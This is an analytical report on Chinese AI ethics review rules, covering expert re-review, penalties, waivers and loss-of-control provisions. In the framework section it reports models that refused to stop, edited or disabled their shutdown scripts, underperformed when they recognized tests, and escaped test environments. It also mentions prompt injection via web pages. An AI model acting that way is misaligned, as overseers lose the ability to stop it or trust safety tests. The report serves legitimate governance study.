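Expert re-review has a weaker legal basis. Article 103 requires the state to improve its systems for review and oversight but does not mention outside panels. A company could argue that giving a panel a veto amounts to a licensing requirement, which a normative document cannot create. The authorities could reply that the panel only gives an opinion and the company's own committee makes the final decision. The drafters may have left the final decision to the committee for this reason. Either way, the company would be challenging ten powerful bodies, and it probably depends on several of them for permits or funding.

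Provincial guidance has the same limits. Chongqing's guidance is, by its own terms, an administrative normative document, so it cannot add a fine for breaking the national rules. Its extra category, which covers the supply and use of AI, might also be open to challenge if it adds duties with no basis in higher law.

Article 107 of the law is much broader than the re-review list. It prohibits research and development that endangers national security, the public interest or human health, or that violates scientific ethics. If a company knowingly trained a model that was likely to escape its control, officials could invoke this ban without deciding whether the autonomy entry covers the model. But the article contains no test for when a project becomes too dangerous, so officials would find the ban much easier to apply after an accident than before one. This is a serious weakness when the accident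 may be irreversible.

The law leaves other matters concerning defense research to the State Council and the Central Military Commission. A military project might therefore follow separate rules, although the commission's science and technology committee signed the 2023 Measures.

### Violations and who investigates them

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures lists what an institution or its researchers must not do:

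- obtain approval by fraud, or forge or alter approval documents
- start a listed activity without passing the first review and expert re-review
- start any other activity without the approval it needs
- go beyond what the committee approved
- interfere with a review

The list ends with a catch-all for other breaches. The valve company would break the second rule if it began work after its committee's vote but before the panel agreed. If it later moved its agent from the cooling water to the reactor without asking, it would break the fourth.

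Under Article 48, the committee and its members commit a violation if they use false information to help a project pass review, abuse their powers or neglect their duties. A member who knowingly called the valve agent an ordinary control program to avoid re-review would clearly breach the article.

The case is harder if the committee sincerely concludes that the agent is not highly autonomous and the provincial authority later disagrees. Article 47 does not require intent, so the company has arguably started a listed activity without re-review. But the Administrative Penalty Law requires penalties to be proportionate to the facts and the harm, and the company could point out that neither document defines high autonomy. The entry's vagueness therefore weakens both the duty and its enforcement.

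Institutions are the first to investigate internal violations. If an engineer at the valve company starts testing the agent without approval, the company must investigate and hold the engineer responsible. If the company or its head is suspected, the department above it investigates. A private company usually has no such department, so the province's science and technology department investigates instead.

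This arrangement works reasonably well when a researcher breaks the company's rules, but badly when the researcher does what the company wants, because the company can treat the matter as one engineer's error and the province may never hear of it. Article 50 lets provinces and ministries organize investigations of major cases, but someone must first alert them. For state-funded projects, the body that manages the funding organizes the investigation, which gives the state another way to find out.

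### What a violator can lose

The 2023 Measures leave penalties to "laws, administrative regulations, and relevant provisions", in CSET's translation. 顾, 尤 and colleagues conclude that liability must come from sources such as the Civil Code, the Criminal Law and the Law on Progress of Science and Technology.

Article 113 of the last of these fits a skipped re-review most closely, since it covers breaches of the rules for managing research. The authorities can set a deadline for correcting the breach and issue a warning or public reprimand. They can also recover or suspend state funding and end state-funded work. In serious cases, they can ban the violator from state-funded research for a time.

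Article 112 applies if the work itself endangers the public or violates ethics. The authorities can order the violator to correct the breach. If the project received state money or made illegal gains, they must end the project, recover any state money and confiscate any illegal gains. In serious cases they publicize the violation and temporarily bar the violator from state-funded research and from applying for permits for related research.

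The English versions of Article 112 differ on who can order a correction. China Daily's version lists only the competent administrative department. CSET's translation of the law also lists the researcher's employer, and the Chinese text that 顾, 尤 and colleagues quote supports that reading. For a company's researchers, the first order to stop might therefore come from the company that assigned them the work.

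Neither article sets a fine for violating research ethics. Article 112 refers to administrative penalties "according to law" in serious cases, but officials would have to find the specific penalty in another provision. The same article expressly provides for fines when someone fabricates research results. It therefore expressly allows a fine for a researcher who invents test data for the valve agent, but not for a company that builds the agent without review.

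Most of the other sanctions affect state funding. A university laboratory that lost its grants for several years might have to close. Under Article 107, the authorities also record serious violators in a database of research misconduct, which could damage an academic career. A private AI company that pays for its own research has much less to lose. The public reprimand would embarrass it, and a ban on permit applications would hurt it if it made cars or medical devices, but neither would necessarily stop it from training a model for its own use.

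The authorities could still order such a company to correct its violation, which presumably means stopping work until the project passes both reviews. Ignoring the order would probably make the case serious enough for the heavier sanctions. A Chinese company would also rarely want to defy a provincial government, whatever the statute allows. The strength of this informal pressure depends on how much the government cares about ethics review and how much it wants the company to succeed.

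Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures looks tougher. It directs the authorities to punish violations under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and other provisions. The August 2025 draft, in CSET's translation, named only the last of these four laws. Some of the added laws allow very large fines. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, for example, a company can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of its annual turnover for a serious violation.

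But the authorities can impose a penalty under one of these laws only if a company violates that law, since the 2026 AI Measures cannot create new penalties. If a hospital's triage system leaks patients' records, the authorities may well fine the hospital for the leak. The valve agent reads temperatures and pressures, so skipping its re-review would not break the law on personal information. The longer list of laws therefore adds least where the danger comes from what a system does rather than the data it handles.

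If the valve agent kills someone, the company could owe compensation and its managers could face criminal charges. The missing review might count as evidence of carelessness, but prosecutors would bring the charge under another law, as they did in He Jiankui's case. These penalties may deter a company from ignoring a known danger, but they are less useful if its managers believe the system is safe.

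### Lawful ways around re-review

A developer may also be able to avoid the outside panel legally. A ministry's special rules for its own sector override both sets of measures, provided that those rules are in the spirit of the measures. According to 顾, 尤 and colleagues, the April 2023 draft had required special rules to be no less strict than the measures. They think the looser wording gives ministries more freedom to adjust the strictness of reviews. A ministry could use that freedom to design a better review for driverless cars or a less strict one.

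The 2026 AI Measures apply to activities "within the territory" (境内) of the People's Republic. CSET's translator explains in a note on the draft that this term does not include Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan. A mainland company that trains its model in Hong Kong could therefore argue that the AI rules do not cover the work. The argument might fail because the 2023 Measures do not contain the same territorial limit, but neither document addresses the case.

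The most important exemption is for projects that the state already regulates. Under Article 34 of the 2023 Measures, a listed activity may be exempt from expert re-review if the state regulates it through administrative approval or similar measures and the regulators' requirements include compliance with ethics. 顾, 尤 and colleagues expected this to cover clinical trials and work with human genetic resources that already needed state approval.

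Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures widens the waiver. It mentions registration and filing as well as approval, and says the waiver can apply to generative AI services, recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Filing is usually less demanding for a company than approval. The article also drops a sentence from the 2023 Measures that required regulators and institutions to carry out their ethics duties strictly, although that sentence may still apply through the general fallback to the 2023 Measures. The August 2025 draft already contained the wider waiver.

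The wording of the second condition is somewhat unclear. In CSET's translation of the 2023 text, ethics must be a condition for approval "and" part of the regulatory content, while Geopolitechs' translation of the 2026 text has "or". The Chinese has only a comma between the two phrases. "Or" makes more sense in 2026, because ethics could hardly be a condition for approval when a filing is not an approval.

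The waiver removes only the outside panel. The company's committee must still approve the project before work begins, and the project stays on the re-review list, so the rules on follow-up reviews and registration should still apply. Neither document specifies who decides whether a project qualifies. The company would probably decide first, just as its committee decides whether the project is on the list.

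### The argument for the waiver

In its explanation of the 2026 AI Measures in 中国电子报, the industry ministry defends the waiver as a way to reduce companies' compliance burden, which is a reasonable aim. A public chatbot that could sway opinion probably falls under the entry on public opinion. The same ability also triggers a service filing, which is the registration and security assessment that internet regulators require. Without the waiver, the chatbot's developer might have to satisfy both the regulators and an expert panel about much the same risk.

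The panels would also have a lot of work. If all 346 generative AI services that companies had filed by April 2025 had needed re-review, the authorities would have had to fill at least 1,730 panel seats. Experts reviewing ordinary chatbots would have less time for the valve agent. A specialized regulator may also know its field better than five people a province brings together for a single case.

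These arguments are strongest when the other check covers the same danger and happens early enough to influence the design, but often neither is true in the cases that matter most for loss of control.

### What the waiver leaves in place

For the public chatbot, the proof of ethics review that, according to Geopolitechs, accompanies an algorithm filing would help meet the waiver's second condition. But that proof might be only the approval of the company's own committee. The regulators would then be relying on the committee's decision, and their involvement would be the reason no outside expert needs to check it.

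This may not matter much for an ordinary chatbot, since the filing and the entry on public opinion both focus on content. If the company connects the chatbot to insulin pumps so that it can adjust patients' doses without asking a doctor, the autonomy entry probably applies as well. The company could argue that its service filing still excuses it from re-review, because Article 26 exempts an activity as a whole and does not distinguish between the risks that put it on the list. A content check would then replace expert review of the chatbot's effects on patients.

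A stricter reading would require the other regulator to have examined the same risk. This fits the purpose of avoiding double review, since nobody has reviewed the pumps and a first review would not duplicate anything. The article also says that re-review "may no longer be required", which suggests that an authority could still insist on it. But the text does not state the stricter requirement, and a company that wants to move quickly has reason to prefer the looser reading.

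Article 26 also does not specify when an activity must be subject to regulation to qualify for the waiver, and a service filing comes much later than expert re-review. If a planned filing is enough, the company can finish developing the system before anyone outside has looked at it. If the filing must already exist, the waiver mainly helps companies that are improving a service they have already filed.

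The case for the waiver is stronger for driverless cars and medical devices, because their regulators examine physical safety. Article 34 fits well if the state must approve a surgical robot's clinical trial and requires ethics approval for it. The drug regulator probably knows more about surgical risk than a provincial panel. But engineers may have worked on the robot for years before the trial, and approval of the trial does not clearly exempt that earlier work from re-review.

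It is unclear whether vehicle approval makes ethics a requirement for the robotaxi. A demanding test of the car's brakes and sensors meets the waiver's second condition only if the rules also require compliance with research ethics. Oddly, a car that has passed strict safety tests may therefore still need the panel's review, while a chatbot that controls insulin pumps may avoid it because its filing included an ethics certificate.

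The waiver does not apply to a system that never reaches the public and needs no other approval. An agent that manages a company's own data center has no service filing to replace re-review, and neither does a laboratory model. If these systems are on the list, the duty applies in full. This is the waiver's best feature for reducing the risk of loss of control, but it helps less than it seems to, because these are the systems the autonomy entry is least certain to cover.

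Many companies use the same model for laboratory experiments and public services. A developer might train a general-purpose model, let it run experiments in the laboratory for six months and then release a chatbot based on it. The developer could present the whole project as the development of one generative AI service and claim the waiver for all of it. A careful authority would require a separate re-review of the laboratory work, but only if it knew about that work, and the developer would have had no reason to apply.

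## How the measures have been applied since December 2023

Provincial authorities have little record of developers that never apply for re-review, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many projects the panels have missed. There is better evidence about the earlier step, review by the company's own ethics committee. Xia Ting, Wang Liqi and Ge Haitao surveyed 313 institutions about how they handle research ethics and found that few of the companies had a committee (*创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, 2026).

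### A survey of 313 institutions

The questionnaire went to institutions that had carried out national research projects in biomedicine and public health since 2016. Each institution was to answer once, through the head of its ethics committee or ethics office. The 386 responses came in between May and July 2024, five to eight months after the 2023 Measures took effect. Xia and colleagues removed duplicates and institutions that did not work in fields such as medicine, the life sciences or AI, which left 313 responses.

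| Type of institution | Surveyed | Had an ethics committee | Had one with at least seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 99 | 86 (87%) | 76 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (78%) | 47 |
| Hospitals and other medical institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 53 |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19%) | 4 |

Of the 17 company committees, 13 had fewer than the seven members that the 2023 Measures require, so only four of the 89 companies had a committee of the required size. The hospitals' perfect score is unsurprising because the 2016 rules already required medical institutions to have ethics committees.

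The 85 companies may not all have been breaking the rules, because not every company needs its own committee, and those without one can use another institution's. A drug company may also leave the review of a clinical trial to the hospital that runs it. The 13 companies whose committees were too small are harder to excuse, because they had evidently decided that they needed a committee.

Besides the problem of size, Xia and colleagues found that committees at universities, institutes and companies alike had too few members with a background in ethics, law or sociology. Biomedical specialists made up a large share of members, partly because of the choice of sample.

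Of the 89 companies, 84 said they assessed the risks of their research and 67 said they had a way of monitoring ethical risks. But most of these companies had no committee of their own to review a project that the assessment flagged. The committee figures are probably more reliable than the other answers, because respondents were describing their own employers and could more easily exaggerate risk monitoring than invent a committee.

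Of the 89 companies, 47 had written ethics rules, mostly for work with human subjects or laboratory animals. These companies generally lacked procedures for reviewing a project from start to finish or for handling an emergency. More than three in ten companies had never held ethics training. Institutions of all types that did train people relied on lectures and on reading official documents, with little practice on simulated cases. This matters for the autonomy entry because judging whether a system is highly autonomous is a skill people learn from cases.

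### What the survey suggests about AI developers

A biomedical sample cannot show what share of AI developers have an ethics committee. Some of the 313 institutions may also work on AI, but Xia and colleagues give no separate figures for them. The 89 companies had all taken part in state-funded research, unlike private developers that fund all their own work. They are also a tiny fraction of the roughly 504,000 high-tech companies that Xia and colleagues count in China.

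Ethics review has been normal in biomedicine for years, and companies in the field could lose their grants over a serious breach. Yet few of them had a proper ethics committee in mid-2024, so the typical AI company had probably not done much better.

The largest AI developers could be exceptions, since they can afford full-time ethics staff and get more attention from officials. They are also the companies most likely to build a system that people could not stop, so a survey of the 20 biggest developers would be more useful for studying loss of control than a survey of 1,000 small ones.

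The survey is also more than two years old, and the 2026 AI Measures have since put more pressure on AI companies. But when the industry ministry issued those measures, its explanation in 中国电子报 listed inadequate technical means, incomplete standards and a shortage of tools among the companies' problems with ethics governance. The ministry had some reason to stress these problems because it was presenting its own remedy, but it also knows the industry better than most.

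An institution can have a committee that is unable to do the work. Some institutions that the researchers visited complained of a shortage of qualified reviewers, inconsistent standards and procedures that outsiders could not follow. Some also saw gaps in how committees tracked projects after approval, which is when a change in an AI system's abilities would show up.

Two years later, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University made a similar complaint in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026), a set of interviews in a Chinese science newspaper. Liu thinks committees differ widely in their ability to review projects, and wants those without an expert in the technology under review to hire an independent adviser. Liu was talking about medicine, where committees have had the most practice, and a new committee at an AI company has had much less.

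### Registrations and published re-reviews

Institutions must register their ethics committees and any projects on the re-review list on a national platform, so the state probably has its own count of both. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China prepared a user manual for the platform, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023), in November 2023, a month before the rules took effect. It describes separate procedures for registering committees and listed projects.

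The number of registrations on the platform would be the best single measure of whether anyone uses expert re-review, but two web searches found no totals. A third search found no published re-review under the autonomy entry. The searches did not cover penalties, the committees of leading AI developers or the results of the industry ministry's pilot.

Unpublished cases may well exist. Experts on a panel must keep what they learn confidential, and a company has little reason to announce that officials considered its product risky enough for a second review. The lack of published cases could therefore mean either that hardly anyone uses the system or that it operates without publicity.

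Chongqing's December 2024 guidance, in force since February 2025, is the most detailed local example so far of how the measures are applied. Its article on expert re-review mostly restates the national procedure and does not explain how the city will choose the experts, which is the part the national rules leave most open.

The guidance has forms attached for institutions to report to the city. Within 30 days of setting up a committee, an institution reports how many of its members specialize in AI, medicine, the life sciences, ethics and law. By 31 March each year, it returns a form that includes the number of projects sent to expert re-review. The city's science and technology bureau should by now have received two rounds of these annual forms, so it probably knows how many re-reviews local institutions have reported.

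The yearly form has boxes for the number of meetings, training sessions and appeals, but none for which entry on the list a project fell under, whether the panel agreed, or which projects the committee rejected. An official who read only these returns could see that a committee was busy, but not whether it had ever stopped a project. A separate form for each project records the panel's opinion, so the bureau could find out by collecting and reading those forms.

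### The pilot's target of three re-reviews

The industry ministry's six-month pilot required at least three expert re-reviews per province, so it should have produced much better records by the time it ended on 30 November 2026. According to SESEC, the ministry planned to check progress every month and track the reviews. The program would also build a database of ethics risk cases and produce more than five standards. The cities were to submit summary reports at the end.

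If the provinces met the target, documented re-reviews of AI projects now exist, though they may never be made public. Three is a low target for a province with hundreds of AI companies. The target also suggests that few provinces had carried out many re-reviews before, since the ministry probably wouldn't have needed to set a minimum if they were already routine.

A province could also have met its target without reviewing any autonomous systems. Projects under the entry on public opinion are probably easier to find, because many companies build software that reaches large audiences. Regions that did well were promised publicity, favorable policies and funding, which encourages officials to finish their reviews but not necessarily to choose the hardest cases.

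The summary reports could answer many questions about how the measures have been applied if the ministry published them. A useful report would give the number of projects under each entry, how often the panel disagreed with the committee, and what the developers had to change. Even one anonymous account of a panel asking for a shutdown test would be the first public sign that reviewers treat the autonomy entry as a rule about control.

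### Selective enforcement

Outside observers have described the enforcement of AI rules by China's internet regulator and science ministry as selective and uneven. They also call it campaign-style, meaning that officials pursue one problem hard for a while and then move on to another. This criticism concerns Chinese AI regulation as a whole, and the internet regulator has only a small part in ethics review. The criticism is still relevant here because the science ministry runs the system that the 2023 Measures created.

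Campaigns work best against problems that officials can see from outside the company. If a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, parents complain and the regulator can check the app. But if a company's committee wrongly decides that an agent is not highly autonomous, that decision stays in the company's files.

Xia and colleagues also heard from the institutions they visited that the means of holding people responsible for ethics violations were still incomplete. They recommend detailed rules for supervision, with more attention to riskier projects, and serious treatment of violators as a deterrent. That they made these recommendations in a January 2026 journal issue, more than two years after the 2023 Measures took effect, suggests that deterrence was not yet working.

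Local interests could further weaken enforcement. The provincial government that convenes a private company's expert panel and investigates its violations also wants the investment, jobs and prestige that a successful AI developer brings. A provincial science department would need the ministry's support to delay the province's best-known company over the meaning of "highly autonomous". The ministry could provide that support through the pilot's monthly checks, but these lasted only six months.

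The authorities might still act on a flagrant case. Campaign-style enforcement can be very severe once the leadership cares about a problem, and an accident involving an autonomous system might well lead to a campaign.

### New committees in companies, universities and cities

The China University of Mining and Technology was among the institutions that acted quickly, approving its own review rules on 4 December 2023, three days after the national ones took effect. The university's *中国矿业大学科技伦理审查工作办法* (2023) covers AI as well as medicine and the life sciences, and repeats the national categories of work that needs review. Copying the national text is a reasonable start, but it also reproduces the gaps, so a researcher there would get no extra help in deciding which systems are highly autonomous.

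More recently, companies have begun to advertise their committees. In June 2026, less than three months after the ministry announced the 2026 AI Measures, the social networking company Soul App set up a committee on AI ethics and governance, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). The report links the committee to AI's growing role in social networking and emotional companionship, especially among young people.

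The timing suggests that the new rules may have influenced the company, but a separate regulation on AI companions was about to take effect in July and could explain the move equally well. An announcement is also weak evidence of a committee's power. The important question is whether the committee has ever rejected a product that the company wanted to launch, which companies seldom disclose. A companion app is also very different from the laboratory model or the valve agent, so its committee will probably focus on children and emotional dependence, as it should.

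Cities are setting up their own ethics bodies. In 2025, Shanghai formed its first municipal science and technology ethics committee, which adopted working rules and held its first meeting. A standing committee could help the city find experts for re-review panels and apply the same standard across cases. Many of China's AI researchers work in Shanghai, so the city may also find it easier than most provinces to appoint people who understand the systems. But this work was still at an early stage when the committee first met, although the duty had existed since December 2023.

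### Standards and centers for reviewers

Most of the practical help for reviewers of AI projects has appeared since the 2026 AI Measures or is still to come. According to AI Safety in China, the two state institutes that write the standards on risk assessment and reviewers' skills also plan standards for ethics committees and service centers. The pilot asked cities to turn review methods that had worked into formal standards, and let them try certifying companies' systems for managing AI ethics.

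A standard that listed the signs of high autonomy, with examples, could make the autonomy entry much more effective. It would make it harder for committees to approve projects without proper scrutiny and help provinces prove violations. A standard that covered only the number of meetings and the format of minutes would mostly improve record-keeping. Certification carries the same risk, because an auditor can check that a company has a review procedure much more easily than whether the procedure catches dangerous systems.

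According to MLex, the service center that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology was still preparing in August would advise companies and review their projects. More than four months after the ministry announced the 2026 AI Measures, a small company without a committee therefore had fewer places to go for help than the text of the measures suggests.

Researchers are also trying to automate part of the work. In July 2026, a team led by Wang Guoyu, a philosopher at Fudan University, and two groups of AI researchers there presented the second version of an AI agent for ethics review, described in Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026). Such a tool could help a committee that has seven members but little experience, for example by pointing out that an application lacks an emergency plan. It would be less useful if the application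 were complete but wrong. It could also speed up approvals by a committee that already reviews applications without much thought.

### The guideline on medical imaging

The most concrete new guidance covers only research on AI that analyzes medical images, such as CT and ultrasound scans. The science ministry released this ethics guideline in August 2026, and the medical subcommittee of the national ethics commission drafted it. Zhang Jun, a radiologist quoted in Liu Yin's *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (2026), sees it as a step from general principles to detailed guidance.

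Under the guideline, developers have to show through tests that an algorithm gives repeatable results and still works with other machines, in other hospitals and on other groups of patients. They must also look for bias and correct it at each stage, from collecting data to evaluating the finished program. One of the guideline's six principles is safety and controllability, which Qu Jingjing of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory explains as managing risk over the system's whole life, with prevention beforehand, control during use and a response afterward.

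The imaging guidelines' strongest safeguard is a limit on autonomy. Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that the program's output cannot serve as the final diagnosis and that the doctor keeps the final decision. A developer that follows this rule will build a program that advises the doctor, which probably also keeps the project outside the measures' entry on highly autonomous decision systems. But a busy radiologist may just click to approve the program's output, as a nurse may when confirming a triage ranking.

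Similar guidance for AI agents would make expert re-review much more useful. Reviewers of the valve agent could then expect test results from several plants, with different equipment and faults, showing how quickly the agent stops when an operator tells it to. The science ministry has also issued ethics guidelines for driving automation and robots. None of the three is about general-purpose agents or models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, so they help reviewers most with systems that do one kind of job.

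Medical imaging was also an easy place to start. Hospitals had functioning ethics committees, doctors knew what a wrong diagnosis looks like, and a program that reads scans can act on its own only if someone gives it the means. Wang Guoyu, who sits on the subcommittee behind the guideline, still expects the guideline to work only if hospitals, developers, researchers and committees all change how they operate, with committees getting better at handling risks that change during a project.

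### The national ethics society

The ethics society founded in November 2026 could help with the shortage of skills that Xia and colleagues found. Its first president, Mei Hong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wants it to connect engineers and natural scientists with scholars in the humanities and social sciences. According to Xinhua, it will work on norms and standards, give professional advice and promote training.

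But the society was founded more than four and a half years after the government called for one, and nearly three years after companies were required to review their projects. As an academic body, it can teach committees to recognize a highly autonomous system, but the provinces and ministries still have to find out which committees need this training.

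## Whether other Chinese rules come closer

Even a better-trained committee would still apply rules that never mention loss of control. Several other Chinese documents do mention it, and some are only months old. This section compares them with the ethics review on five points: whether the document is binding; whether it applies during research, during use inside the company, or only at public release; whether it names loss of control; what it requires someone to examine; and what happens if the system fails or the developer breaks the rule.

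| Rule | Legal force | Stage reached | Names loss of control? | What someone examines | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review (2023 Measures and 2026 AI Measures) | Low rank, but a law requires ethics review | Research, before work starts | No | The project plan, including whether users can intervene | Order to correct, loss of state funding |
| Generative AI measures and service filing (2023) | Ministry rules | Public release | No | Mostly content | Suspension of the service |
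| Rules on AI companions (2026) | Binding | Public release | No | Emotional harm and child protection | Provider must help a user in crisis |
| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law (2025) | Law, but no duty for developers | None in particular | No | Nothing specific | Nothing for developers |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 to 2026) | Voluntary | Research to everyday use | Yes | Model behavior, including resistance to shutdown | Nothing directly |
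| Standards committee's report on agent safety (2026) | None | Development and use | Indirectly | 11 security threats | Nothing directly |
| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Policy document | Mostly use | Yes | Users' authority and agents' behavior | Recalls in sensitive sectors, under other rules |
| Notice on devices with AI agents (November 2026) | Tied to a license | Sale and updates | No | Permissions, fraud risk, data security | New tests after a major change |
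| Expert proposals for an AI law | None yet | Research onward | Two of three | Extreme risks | Refusal of a permit, in one draft |

No rule does well on all five questions. The documents that mention loss of control are not binding on developers, and the binding rules on public services do not cover models that stay in the laboratory. Of the rules in the table that are now in force, only the ethics review requires approval before development begins.

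### Filing a public service

China's measures on generative AI services have applied since August 2023. They are ministry rules, so they rank above the 2023 Measures. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation. A company whose public chatbot could sway public opinion must complete a service filing. Such a company may never have had research grants, so losing the right to offer its product is a much more serious threat than losing grants.

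But the measures exclude generative AI that is not offered to the public in mainland China, so they require no filing for the laboratory model. In a *Science* article summarized in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a group of Chinese experts argue that China helps innovation by regulating service providers while exempting scientific research and the open release of models. The group includes the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the exemption has support among the people most likely to advise on changing it. However, the experts suggest more caution with the most advanced models.

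The exclusion is not quite complete, because the measures also set duties on training data that a company planning to launch a chatbot has to consider while it builds the model. But those duties concern whether the data are lawful and of good quality, so a company could meet all of them with a model that does not respond to stop commands.

Extending the assessment to dangerous capabilities, as Hogue-Spears proposes, would improve the examination but would not make it any earlier.

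The rules on AI companions also apply to public services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The December 2025 draft required "manual take-over" in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking about suicide. According to AI Safety in China, the final version instead requires the provider to take necessary measures, including offering help, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

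Manual takeover would have had a person take over a conversation to help the user. The term sounds like a rule against loss of control, but nobody expected the chatbot to resist. The duty would still have made companies keep staff who could interrupt an AI system at short notice.

AI Safety in China says that the final version removed requirements that the industry would have struggled to meet at scale. Developers of other systems could likewise object that human oversight is hard to provide at scale. This objection would be less convincing from the valve company, which needs a few operators in one plant, than from a chatbot provider with millions of users.

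The final rules are also narrower than the draft. They apply only to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction" and expressly exclude productivity assistants. They therefore don't cover a coding agent with internet access, however independently it works.

### A law addressed to the state

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of anything in the table. China added it in October 2025, in the law's first revision since 2017. Under the article, the state is to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power. The state is also to improve ethics guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, and promote the use of AI in cybersecurity.

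Article 20 assigns all of this work to the government. Concordia AI notes that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and reads it as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. This reading is convincing, because it is hard to see how the valve company could violate Article 20, whatever it built.

Article 20 might still be useful to officials, who need a basis in higher law before they add to companies' duties. A ministry could cite it to require risk assessments for advanced models, or to support ethics review, since it mentions ethics guidelines. But an instruction to improve oversight is a weak basis for a duty as heavy as expert re-review.

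### The framework that names the danger

China's most explicit official account of loss of control over AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to The Straits Times, the first version, from September 2024, included a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources, replicates itself and competes with people for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

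Sheehan and Singer report that Version 2.0 also called for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. A circuit breaker here automatically cuts a system off when it crosses a limit. Neither the 2023 Measures nor the 2026 AI Measures contains safeguards this specific.

A year later, the committee described some of these dangers as having already happened. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when users told them to and that changed or disabled the shutdown script. Some models recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of test environments into real outside systems. This last example probably refers to incidents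 like Anthropic's.

According to the framework, such behavior makes it harder to control a system, interrupt it and trust the results of safety tests. Its preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process exceed their ability to foresee and control it. This describes the laboratory model fairly well.

An ethics committee would learn much more from this account than from the word "controllability" in the 2023 Measures. It could ask whether the company has checked that the model cannot edit its own shutdown script, or whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The framework also has guidelines for every stage from model development to everyday use, so it covers laboratory work, which the service filing does not. An appendix deals with managing the risks of agents.

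A company can ignore the whole framework without breaking a rule. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a standard for measuring companies. Wen also expects companies that follow it to gain their users' trust, but that incentive is weak for a model without outside users.

The ethics review could give the framework some of the force it lacks. An expert panel must judge whether a committee has fully assessed the risks, and it could reasonably doubt this if the committee had overlooked dangers that a national standards body had publicly identified. The panel could then refuse to agree until the company addressed them. Neither set of measures requires or prevents this use of the framework.

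The framework could also become binding through technical standards. Sheehan and Singer think this is likely to happen much faster in China than in the United States. TC260 published a draft plan of standards only four months after the first framework, and ten days after the second framework it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention cover the labeling of AI-generated content, a much easier subject than whether a model obeys a stop command.

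Testing is also lacking. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that there was an urgent need for regular professional tests of safety guardrails, and for tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. If regular tests of ordinary guardrails are still missing, tests for resistance to shutdown are probably even less developed.

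### New rules for AI agents

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became very popular in China in early 2026, made agent safety a national issue. Concordia AI records a series of official warnings, starting with one from the industry ministry's vulnerability database on 5 February. The concerns were mostly practical, such as malicious plugins and hidden instructions on web pages that trick the agent into leaking data.

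TC260 followed with a 90-page report on agent safety. It divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, identifies 11 security threats and proposes measures against them. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. But two of the proposed measures, limits on an agent's autonomy and mechanisms for intervening in the system, suggest some concern about loss of human control, according to AI Safety in China.

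The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. These six include standards for testing agents, connecting them safely and classifying their uses by risk. A general security framework is the most likely to appear soon. The testing standard could help reviewers of the valve agent more than the framework if it tests whether the agent stops on command. For now, the report is a research document and is not binding.

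The government's main policy on agents dates from 8 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), its issuers were the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* calls the document Implementation Opinions.

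The Opinions distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those an agent may make by itself. The user keeps the final say even over the last kind. The valve agent, for example, might adjust the cooling water freely, ask before changing the pressure in the reactor and never restart the plant after an emergency. An ethics committee could ask for the same division, but the 2026 AI Measures do not require it to.

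"Loss of operational control" also appears in the Opinions, in a list of security risks that includes data poisoning, privacy leaks and system vulnerabilities. Given the other items on the list, the phrase may mean little more than an agent that malfunctions while running. The Opinions do call for better tools to detect, block and recover from improper behavior, which would be useful whether the agent is malfunctioning or resisting control.

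Oversight under the Opinions depends on the setting. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses are permissible, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mostly on companies' own assessments, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The valve agent could well fall into the stricter group, where officials might test it and, after an accident, recall it, while the ethics review provides for neither testing nor recalls.

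The Opinions tell officials to use filing, testing and recalls in accordance with existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator without such powers does not gain them. The Opinions also support compulsory standards in areas such as healthcare and transportation. A compulsory standard for how quickly a medical agent must stop on command would be a stronger rule on control than anything in the ethics measures, but no such standard exists yet.

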